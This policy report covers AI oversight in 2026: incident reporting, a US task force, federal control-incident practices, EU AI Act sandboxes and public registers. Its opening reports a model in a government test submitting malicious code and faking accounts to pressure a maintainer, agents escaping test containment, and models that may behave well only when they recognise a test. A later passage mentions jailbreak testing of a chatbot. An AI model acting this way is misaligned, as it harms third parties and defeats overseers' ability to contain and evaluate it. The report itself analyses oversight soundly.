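In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. Nobody was harmed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a separate assessment published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

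The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, which suggests that it hadn't attacked because it thought the target was part of an exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test and behave well during it. Officials who want to confirm a safety claim need to know which explanation is right, and they can't find out by counting attacks.

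The incident also gives reason to doubt that a government tester is safer than the companies it tests. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test with reduced safeguards in the same month. A public institute has to create similar conditions to measure dangerous abilities, so it needs containment at least as good as a developer's. It could cut off internet access altogether, but that would make some tests less realistic. It might be better to give the model copies of real websites and require a person's approval before anything leaves the test environment.

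The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU also do not cover this situation well, because they place duties on developers or providers, and a public body that borrows a model for a test is neither. The institute investigated itself and published the results, and the other detailed account came from the company that built the model. Governments that expect outside inquiries into serious incidents at companies should also accept them for their own laboratories.

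### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House published an executive order and an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. At the launch the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord has four points and centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

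Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

The task force issued its first demand on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed applications on a live government website. The task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this is "not optional". The full statement appears in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

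Reporting incidents is probably optional in law. The statement cites no statute, doesn't define an incident and sets no deadline beyond "immediately". Curi and colleagues point out that it also left enforcement and penalties unclear. Biden's order rested on an Act of Congress that provides for prosecution, whereas the task force referred to a "national security obligation" and to an accord that creates no legal duty. The task force addressed all AI companies, including those that never signed the accord.

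But companies would be unwise to ignore it, because the task force's leaders have real powers in their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can demand information from companies and sue those that deceive consumers. On 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance that mentions the accord and tells companies to have strict internal controls. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something important is also a crime, even in a voluntary report. A company that sends the task force a false account of an incident therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that sends nothing.

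The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it until mid-February 2027, or 120 days, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, as Gold reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). By November Michael was talking about national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but the task force had not published any.

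### The ten voluntary practices

The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed federal advice so far on incidents during training and testing. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
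|---|---|
| Prepare | Install technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Work with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The document's most useful contribution to reporting is its definition of a "control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving doesn't by itself count. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.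 There is also a separate category for near misses and a channel for reporting them.

The federal definition fits the summer's events much better than California's does. Under it, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's agent gained on 26 May would probably have counted as a control incident that day, or at least as a near miss, although OpenAI would still have been free not to disclose it.

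The agencies also ask companies to keep logs that agents can't tamper with, find the root cause of each incident and write up what happened. They warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), METR's president told Congress in October that leading companies now leave this monitoring almost entirely to AI because there is too much data for people to read.

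Another recommendation is to let independent auditors assess these controls. CyberScoop reports that critics want companies to use established cybersecurity firms, not just a small group of nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. The advice is for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which appears to include government institutes. If the British institute had followed all ten practices in July, its test would have been less likely to reach a stranger's software project.

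### Who would the liability proposal protect?

A company that reports an incident candidly hands over evidence of what failed, when staff found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer warns that this evidence could help a prosecutor or someone suing the company as much as it helps an official trying to prevent the next incident. The task force took up this problem in November, but accounts of what it decided differ.

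According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the task force met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. These operators, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, could be victims of AI agents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stresses that Reuters described a discussion, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

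Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of a company that sells AI software tools, goes much further. It reports that the task force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. It also says the meeting took place on a Thursday, but dates it to 14 November, which was a Saturday. Newsroom America provides some support for a formal recommendation. On 23 November it listed an update by the think tank CSIS on the task force's "recommendations on cyberattack liability", but the listing does not identify who would benefit. It is reasonable to think that the task force recommended some kind of relief, but the claim that this relief covers AI developers rests on a weak source.

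Protecting victims who report attacks would help officials check developers' claims even if no developer reported anything. A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent gives the government evidence that the agent's developer did not select. Officials can compare that evidence with what the developer says, as outsiders could compare Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's account. Protecting developers could bring in more self-reports, but officials would still have to check them, and some might come from companies that expected the incident to become public anyway.

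Either kind of protection would also have gaps. Federal agencies can promise only their own restraint, so California's Attorney General and private plaintiffs could still sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share certain technical data about attacks, but it was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. It also seems poorly suited to a developer's explanation of how its own agent escaped.

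Encouraging victims to report might be harder because CISA, the agency that normally works with infrastructure operators, is not on the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could stumble without it. In Congress, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have instead proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham, 2026). Developers facing that liability would be more careful with their agents, but they might also be more cautious about what they disclose.

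### Why governments ask, and what happens when companies refuse

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has produced results. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them in a day. The UK institute tested Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview in about a week. The EU's AI Office can compel a company to open its model to testing, but four months after gaining that power, it had not announced any evaluations. The formal procedure is slower, and the company may fight it in court.

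Trust also affects what testers receive. A company that expects help with its security may volunteer a prototype that officials didn't know to ask for, and explain how to run it. The explanation helps because a badly run test usually makes a model look less capable than it is. A company under a legal order has more reason to send only what the order specifies. Testers who see new models every few months also build skills that a regulator doesn't gain if it never uses its powers.

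Voluntary agreements with the US government have also proved more durable than its one attempt to compel AI developers to report. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed under Biden survived the change of president, although the US institute renegotiated them.

The argument against relying on voluntary agreements is that a company can refuse or delay testing. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute access before release. More of them cooperate now, but no agreement requires a company to disclose a model that only its own staff use, or to let testers back in after a critical report. METR's investigators admitted that they worried about losing future invitations, and officials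 who depend on invitations have the same reason to soften their criticism.

A developer's refusal to cooperate is a smaller problem for checking performance claims, because officials can buy access to a model that is on sale or download one whose weights are public. But if the developer refuses, a government that relies on consent cannot examine an unreleased model, an incident log or a decision that managers made before launch. Claims about these are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

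*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice may make the commitments more accurate, but it will probably also make them fewer and vaguer.

Federal agencies might not use stronger powers well. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted the agencies it needs and is too open to outside interests to be trusted with oversight. Stronger powers would not fix either problem. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That would leave even more of the checking to the companies.

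A sensible compromise would keep the agreements and add a legal right to demand access when a company refuses. Officials could still begin with a phone call, as the EU's do, and most tests would probably go ahead much as they do now. The 2024 draft rule could have provided part of this, since it would have required companies to answer officials' questions even if relations were poor.

The task force has instead tried to make the promises more specific. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), they are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and settle standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards in January. Clear dates make it easy to see whether a company has kept its word. But a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First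 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor by the deadline will not have broken the law.

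## Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Joining a regulatory sandbox under the EU AI Act is voluntary, like the testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, but a statute sets out what the authority can do once a company has joined. The typical participant would be a small firm with an ordinary product, such as software that sorts job applications.

The Act classes hiring software as a high-risk system, along with many AI systems for credit, education and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act does not require public authorities to evaluate and authorise these systems. For hiring software,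 the provider does the whole assessment itself. A sandbox may therefore be the only time an official looks closely at the product before employers start using it.

### From application to exit report

A company applies to a national authority to join a sandbox, and the authority has three months to decide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, opens sandboxes to systems that are not yet on the market or are about to change substantially. Authorities must consider whether the company has a regulatory problem that needs a sandbox, what officials could learn, how the public would benefit, and how mature and innovative the project is, but they need not consider whether the company's claims look doubtful.

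The authority and the company then agree a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan sets out the timetable, the aims, the legal requirements the project will cover, and any trial in real-world conditions. Both sides must agree to later changes, so if an official becomes suspicious about something outside the plan, the company can refuse to add it. The authority can still request more information and keeps its ordinary enforcement powers.

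Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health or transport safety, and only if anonymous or synthetic data would not work. A commercial hiring tool probably wouldn't qualify.

Article 60 covers trials of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The provider sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider can go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. Officials can inspect without warning. In a sandbox, the testing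 plan becomes part of the sandbox plan, so the authority has to agree to it.

If officials find a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, they can suspend the testing or end the company's participation. They must then inform the AI Office, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The draft rules also let them stop a project if the company breaches the plan. But Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", which might make officials hesitate to use these powers.

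When a company finishes in a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that governments approve to assess products) must take both documents "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Commission adopted the final rules on 10 November 2026. According to their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox is not approval to sell the product and creates no presumption that it complies with the Act. Following an official European standard does create that presumption, and Ahern thinks some companies will prefer to do that instead.

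Authorities may not fine a participating company for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on complying with it. The company must still pay for any harm it does to third parties. Article 57 doesn't specifically mention companies that lie to the authority, but a company that misdescribed its system would struggle to show that it had followed guidance in good faith.

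### What an exit report confirms

The draft rules list the minimum contents of the report, and they are modest.

| By signing, the authority confirms | It does not confirm |
|---|---|
| Which development and testing activities the company completed | That these were enough to prove the company's claims |
| Which legal requirements the project examined | That the system meets the Act's other requirements |
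| How the company and officials resolved the questions they studied | That the same solution will work for other customers |
| Which serious incidents are on record | That nobody missed or concealed an incident |

The report also describes the system as it was during the project. If the company retrains it a month later, the new version may behave differently.

How much the authority verifies itself depends on the plan. If officials only read the company's test results, their signature shows that the company presented those results. The signature is much stronger evidence for the company's claims if independent experts ran the tests on data the company had never seen. The draft does not require the report to state who ran each test. This is a serious omission because other authorities are supposed to rely on the report.

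Outsiders may never see the report, because Article 57 allows publication only if both the company and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. Authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports, or extracts from them, which cover incidents and lessons learned. These could reveal common problems, but a customer would still struggle to find out whether a particular company's claim held up.

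### The 2026 amendments

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect six days before that deadline moved it to 2 August 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The delay was sensible, because the Commission did not adopt the detailed rules until three months after the original deadline. A member state can also meet the requirement by setting up a joint sandbox with others or joining an existing one.

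The new deadline still leaves little time for hiring software to go through a sandbox. The duties for such high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A company that applied to a sandbox on 2 August might wait until November for a decision, so it could hardly have an exit report before the duties began.

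The amendments also let the AI Office set up a sandbox at EU level, which the original Act did not provide for (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 57*). The new sandbox is for the AI systems that the Office supervises, mainly products from companies that also made the underlying model. The Commission's proposal also included systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Small and medium-sized companies have priority, although many of the systems that qualify belong to very large ones. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox instead.

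Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which new provisions on real-world testing apply. Niestadt's briefing, written during the negotiations, explains that the aim was to allow such testing for more kinds of high-risk system.

### Spain's pilot

Spain started a pilot sandbox before the deadline. It created the legal basis in November 2023 and selected twelve high-risk systems in April 2025, from fields including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, essential services, machinery and medical diagnostics. The participants applied the Act's requirements to their own systems and assessed their own compliance, with advice from officials and outside experts.

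The pilot's main public output was guidance for other companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the pilot led AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, to publish guidelines in December 2025. The sixteen guides cover subjects such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, and should help companies that can't afford specialist lawyers. But a hospital or an employer can't learn from them whether any of the twelve systems performed as its provider had claimed. The pilot tested whether companies could work with the Act's requirements, which was useful to know before the rules applied, but it tested the companies' claims only indirectly.

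### How officials could test a system

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) breaks the sandbox process into 29 activities, from a helpdesk for possible applicants to monitoring after exit. Its most useful distinction is between controls and testing. Controls are the company's procedures, such as rules for managing data or recording changes, and the authority reviews them by reading documents and inspecting processes. In testing, technical experts, usually from outside the authority, run the system to measure what it does.

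A company could choose a review of its controls alone or add testing. The paper illustrates the first option with an invented start-up whose emotion-recognition software has uses that include recruitment. Officials review its controls for three months, find small problems with documentation and approve a six-month live trial. Independent experts do not test whether the software works before that trial. The paper also overlooks the Act's ban on most emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment.

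When there is testing, the experts turn each aim into a type of test, choose a recognised method, set up the test environment, run the tests and report back. In the paper, the provider and the experts define the aims, and the provider may run the tests under the experts' guidance. This division of labour is reasonable for a company that wants to improve its product, but an authority that wants to check a claim should set at least some of the aims itself.

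Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) address this conflict of interest in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. They warn that a provider who influences the choice of tests can make a system look good by leaving some out. Their open-source software lists the tests the parties selected in the report, so an official can see which were left out. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests. The software is designed to keep a log, and anyone with an earlier digital fingerprint of that log can detect later changes. Such a log would show whether anyone had altered a result, but not whether the test was a good one.

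The researchers tried part of the software in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that stood in for the national authority. The pilot tested an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps companies write data-protection assessments in English, French and Italian. The testers used a public collection of jailbreak prompts, and a fair number worked. The start-up then added protections, and the chatbot did better in a second run. The results were included in an appendix to the exit report.

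In this case, sandbox testing uncovered a fault before launch. However, the paper does not give the success rates. The chatbot also faced the same public benchmark both times, so the new protections may have worked partly because the developers knew what kind of attack to expect. The pilot produced no tamper-evident logs, so it did not test the feature that matters most if officials distrust a provider.

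### A worked example: "our hiring system is unbiased"

In this invented example, a company enters a sandbox with software that reads job applications and recommends people for interview. Its website calls the system "unbiased". The plan has to replace that word with something measurable, such as recommending the same share of women as of men, or the same share of *qualified* women as of qualified men. If the groups contain different shares of qualified people, a system that made no mistakes would meet the second standard and fail the first. The authority and the company agree to measure both for sex, and to look at age as well. They leave out disability because they have too little data.

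Officials first review the controls and find that the company trained the system on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions, so the system may have learned that employer's prejudices. Independent experts then run it on 2,000 past applications from other employers, half of them from women. A panel that could not see names or sex has judged 400 of the women and 400 of the men qualified.

| | Men | Women |
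|---|---|---|
| Recommended, out of all 1,000 applicants | 300 (30%) | 240 (24%) |
| Recommended, out of 400 qualified applicants | 240 (60%) | 200 (50%) |

The women's overall rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths suggests discrimination, so the company could announce that it had passed. But the gap of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 10 points) is too large to put down to chance, and the gap among qualified people is even larger.

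The experts trace much of the difference to career breaks, which the system penalises. The company changes the model, and the experts test it again on 2,000 new applications, because retesting on the old ones would only show that the company had fixed the cases it knew about. The system now recommends 29 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, a much smaller gap, though the data are still compatible with a gap of up to 5 points against women. The new set contains only 40 women over 50, of whom the system recommends eight. The true rate for this group could be anywhere from about 9 to 36 per cent, so the test cannot show whether older women are at a disadvantage.

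A six-month trial with three employers follows, in which recruiters make the final decisions. The trial shows that one employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of the ranking. The laboratory tests had used a much lower cut-off, and near the top of a list a small difference in scores can become a large difference in interviews. The authority gets the company to warn customers about this.

An accurate exit report would state that experts tested a particular version of the system on 2,000 applications and found no large difference between men and women. It would add that the results for older women were inconclusive, that nobody tested for bias against disabled people, and that a high cut-off needs separate testing. It would not call the system unbiased. If the company leaves that word on its website, the authority can use the report as evidence to challenge it, but the company could still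 keep customers from reading the report.

### The AI Airlock and Utah's AI office

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched its AI Airlock in 2024 for software that counts as a medical device. The five technologies in the pilot included a Philips tool that drafts summaries of X-ray and scan reports, a Lenus Health product that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse, and a Newton's Tree service that monitors hospital AI for declining performance. The MHRA chose seven more technologies for a second phase in 2025.

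The Airlock focuses on problems that existing device rules handle badly, such as language models that invent facts, predictions that doctors can't interpret, and software that becomes less accurate after a hospital installs it. So far it has mainly produced lessons for future guidance. As in the EU, taking part does not mean approval. The narrow scope is an advantage because the MHRA already knows what evidence a medical product needs, while a general AI authority may have to assess products as different as hiring tools and traffic cameras.

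Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by a 2024 state law, can relax rules further by signing agreements that reduce penalties or suspend particular state requirements for a limited time. The first agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office's study of mental-health chatbots also contributed to a 2025 law that restricts how their makers advertise and how they share users' data.

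In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from a company called Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's decision. Doctronic had told officials that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Because this was the company's own figure and came from a different task, Utah required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. The condition is good because it produces evidence about the actual task before the risk increases. But even if doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, which would mean many errors once the software had handled thousands of patients.

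EU authorities cannot suspend the AI Act's requirements in this way, and Ahern lists this among the reasons companies may stay away. Sandboxes for other laws may be more flexible. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), member states agreed to the recommendation in December, and it recognises that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions.

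### What financial sandboxes have shown

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first financial sandbox in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50. About 90 per cent of the firms that completed tests in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

The best evidence concerns investment. Cornelli and colleagues compared British firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards and became about 50 per cent more likely to raise any. Ahern cites this work and a second study as evidence that sandboxes are associated with more investment in financial technology. The results on competition are less clear, since policymakers have reported mixed findings to the World Bank.

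None of this evidence measures how well sandboxes check firms' claims. Investors may have put in more money because the regulator had examined the product, but they may equally have taken admission itself as a sign of quality or expected less legal trouble. A firm can also raise capital and reach the market with a false claim. To find out whether sandboxes catch such claims, researchers would need to record what each firm claimed on entry, compare it with the test results, and then compare complaints and penalties against the firm after launch with those against similar firms outside the sandbox. Ahern notes a general lack of empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

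### Objections and replies

A company that knows its product is unsafe has little reason to invite a regulator in. Ahern adds that even honest companies may worry about confidentiality. Participants will therefore be unrepresentative of the market, and a low rate of faults among them would say little about other companies' products. Defenders can reply that the sandbox exists to help willing companies, and that what officials learn from them improves later inspections of unwilling ones. For example, officials who have seen how career breaks can distort one hiring system know to look for the same fault in others. This works only if the authority also inspects the unwilling companies.

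Regulatory capture is a subtler danger. Officials who have spent months helping a company may come to see its success as their own, and criticising the product later would mean criticising their own advice. Countries also compete for AI businesses. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that providers might choose less strict sandboxes, and Article 58 makes this problem worse by giving participation the same legal effect across the EU. The common rules and templates should limit the differences between sandboxes. Having different officials handle advice and enforcement would also help. The draft rules partly support this separation by requiring the sandbox authority to give market surveillance officials further information on request.

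Companies will also use the sandbox in their marketing. A company can truthfully advertise a product as "tested in the national AI sandbox" even if the product did badly, and customers can't find out because the company can block publication of the exit report. Most buyers will not see the statement in the final rules that a sandbox gives no approval. A simple remedy would be to let companies advertise their participation only if they publish the report, with genuine trade secrets removed.

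Staffing is another constraint. Ahern, drawing on the World Bank's work, describes financial sandboxes as needing a lot of resources and notes that advice centres can help many more small firms. Article 57 requires governments to provide enough resources, but the final rules also let authorities consider their own capacity when choosing participants. Borrowing experts from universities and testing centres would help with technical work, but officials would still need to know enough to notice when a plan left out the important test.

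### Could a sandbox suit frontier models?

The EU-level sandbox is for AI systems, so a developer could bring a chatbot or an agent but not a model on its own. The AI Office already has powers to demand documents about general-purpose models and to test them, and it should use those powers if it doubts what a developer has told it. A sandbox would be a poor substitute, because the developer can decline to join and must agree to the plan. It would also be slow, since an authority can take three months to process an application, and the developer might release another model in that time.

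A sandbox could be more useful for risky real-world trials, such as letting a new agent work on live websites. The Act's exemption for testing before a product goes on the market does not cover real-world tests, so a developer would have a reason to want a sandbox's guidance and protection from fines. In return, the AI Office could require the developer to isolate the agent from other systems, keep complete logs and have a person able to stop the agent. The Office's own experts could check all three before the trial began.

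The protection from fines would need limits. Article 57 refers to "infringements of this Regulation", and a developer might argue that this covers breaches of its separate duties for the underlying model. The plan should rule out that reading. It should also require the developer to report near misses during the trial, because the draft rules provide only for reporting serious incidents, and only where the authority and the company consider a reporting procedure necessary.

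## Public registers in Europe and the US list of medical AI devices

A company that leaves a regulatory sandbox can keep its exit report private, even if the report contains good evidence about its product. Anyone can read an entry in a public register, but often no official has examined the system it describes. The EU is building such a register for high-risk AI systems, and the Dutch and British governments already run registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, lists AI-enabled medical devices only after it has reviewed them.

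### What goes into the EU database

The AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a database of AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing. The database covers finished systems, not the general-purpose models they run on. *Article 71* of the Act requires the Commission to run the database and help people use it, but not to check entries before publishing them.

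Three groups must register before a system goes on the market or into use. The contents below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

| Who registers | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Product name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, countries of sale, any outside certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
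| Provider that has judged its own system not to be high-risk | Product name and purpose, the legal condition the provider relies on, whether the product is still on sale |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection |

The form has no field for accuracy or test results. Readers should still be able to find an accuracy figure for most high-risk systems, because Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state one. Researchers and customers can then test that figure. The declaration of conformity is less useful. Providers of hiring software assess their own products, so the declaration only records that the provider thinks the product complies.

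Private companies that use a high-risk system do not register. A job applicant could learn from the database that a hiring product exists, but not that the supermarket they applied to uses it.

Some entries are closed to the public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Trials in real-world conditions are also visible only to authorities unless the company agrees to publication, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a smuggler could learn a lot from the manual of a border-screening tool. But the secure entries also omit the description of the system's data and logic, the instructions and the declaration of conformity. Officials with access will therefore see less about a police system than the public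 sees about hiring software, unless they ask for more.

Any checking happens after registration. National authorities can use the database to choose which products to investigate with their inspection powers.

### Judging one's own system not to be high-risk

A provider can decide that its product is not high-risk even though it works in one of the listed fields. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

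- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that scores applicants on their likely performance would fall under the high-risk rules. Software that puts CVs into a common layout probably would not. A product that "highlights relevant experience" is harder to classify, and its maker has a reason to call it preparatory work, because that avoids most of the Act's requirements.

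The provider must write down its reasoning for the classification before launch and show it to an authority on request. Article 80 requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has good reason to doubt the classification, but an authority can only doubt the classification of a product it knows about. A provider that misclassified its product to avoid the rules can be fined.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring registration of these systems. According to Niestadt, two telecoms industry groups supported the change, while the EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed it. The cost argument for the change was weak. The Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments could save up to 429.5 million euros a year, but three other changes made up nearly all of that, leaving at most about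 0.25 million from ending registration.

Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The amending regulation, adopted in July 2026, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It deletes two items from the form: the summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is on sale.

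EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, argues that the cuts make it harder for outsiders to tell whether companies classify their systems correctly. The paper slightly overstates the loss when it says the reasons for the exemption have gone, because a provider must still name the condition it relies on. But a condition such as "preparatory task" barely explains why a product that highlights experience doesn't affect who gets an interview. A short summary would have given critics an argument to answer. The missing list of countries also inconveniences officials, since an inspector in Lisbon can't tell from an entry whether the product is sold in Portugal.

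Even the shortened entry has some value because it lets people compare a product with its registered purpose. If a recruiter notices that a product registered as preparatory actually ranks applicants and hides the bottom half, they can complain to the national authority. EDRi points out that under the Commission's original proposal, even enforcement authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves.

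### A duty to register with no database

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems does not exist yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. But the duty to register may already apply. The July amendments postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the registration duty is in the fifth. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026.

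A company could reply that the first section, which defines high-risk systems, does not apply to these products until 2 December 2027. On this reading, no product is legally high-risk under those rules before then, and no provider can rely on Article 6(3) to say that its product is not high-risk. This reading seems more sensible, especially as companies have nowhere to register.

The database will also start with gaps. A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi warns that this gives companies a reason to launch early. A hiring product released in November 2027 could lawfully stay out of the database for years, so its absence would not prove that its maker had broken the law. A missing entry is stronger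 evidence of a violation where systems must be registered before launch, as many public chatbots must be in China.

### How complete are the Dutch and British registers?

The Dutch register contained 1,450 descriptions of algorithms on 5 June 2026, about 40 per cent more than in July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). By then 513 organisations had joined. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and The Hague 43, while Eindhoven, also a large city, had published six. Maastricht had joined without publishing anything, and Gouda had not joined. The dashboard counts only what organisations have submitted, so readers cannot tell from it whether Eindhoven uses few algorithms or has described only a few of those it uses.

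Some ministries have said how much is missing. According to a 2025 letter to parliament on the government publications site Officiële Bekendmakingen, the tax authority had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms, a category below high-risk AI. It had dealt with 39 and published 35. The separate benefits office did not plan to finish publishing until 2026. The delay is notable because the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, is a large part of why people want such a register.

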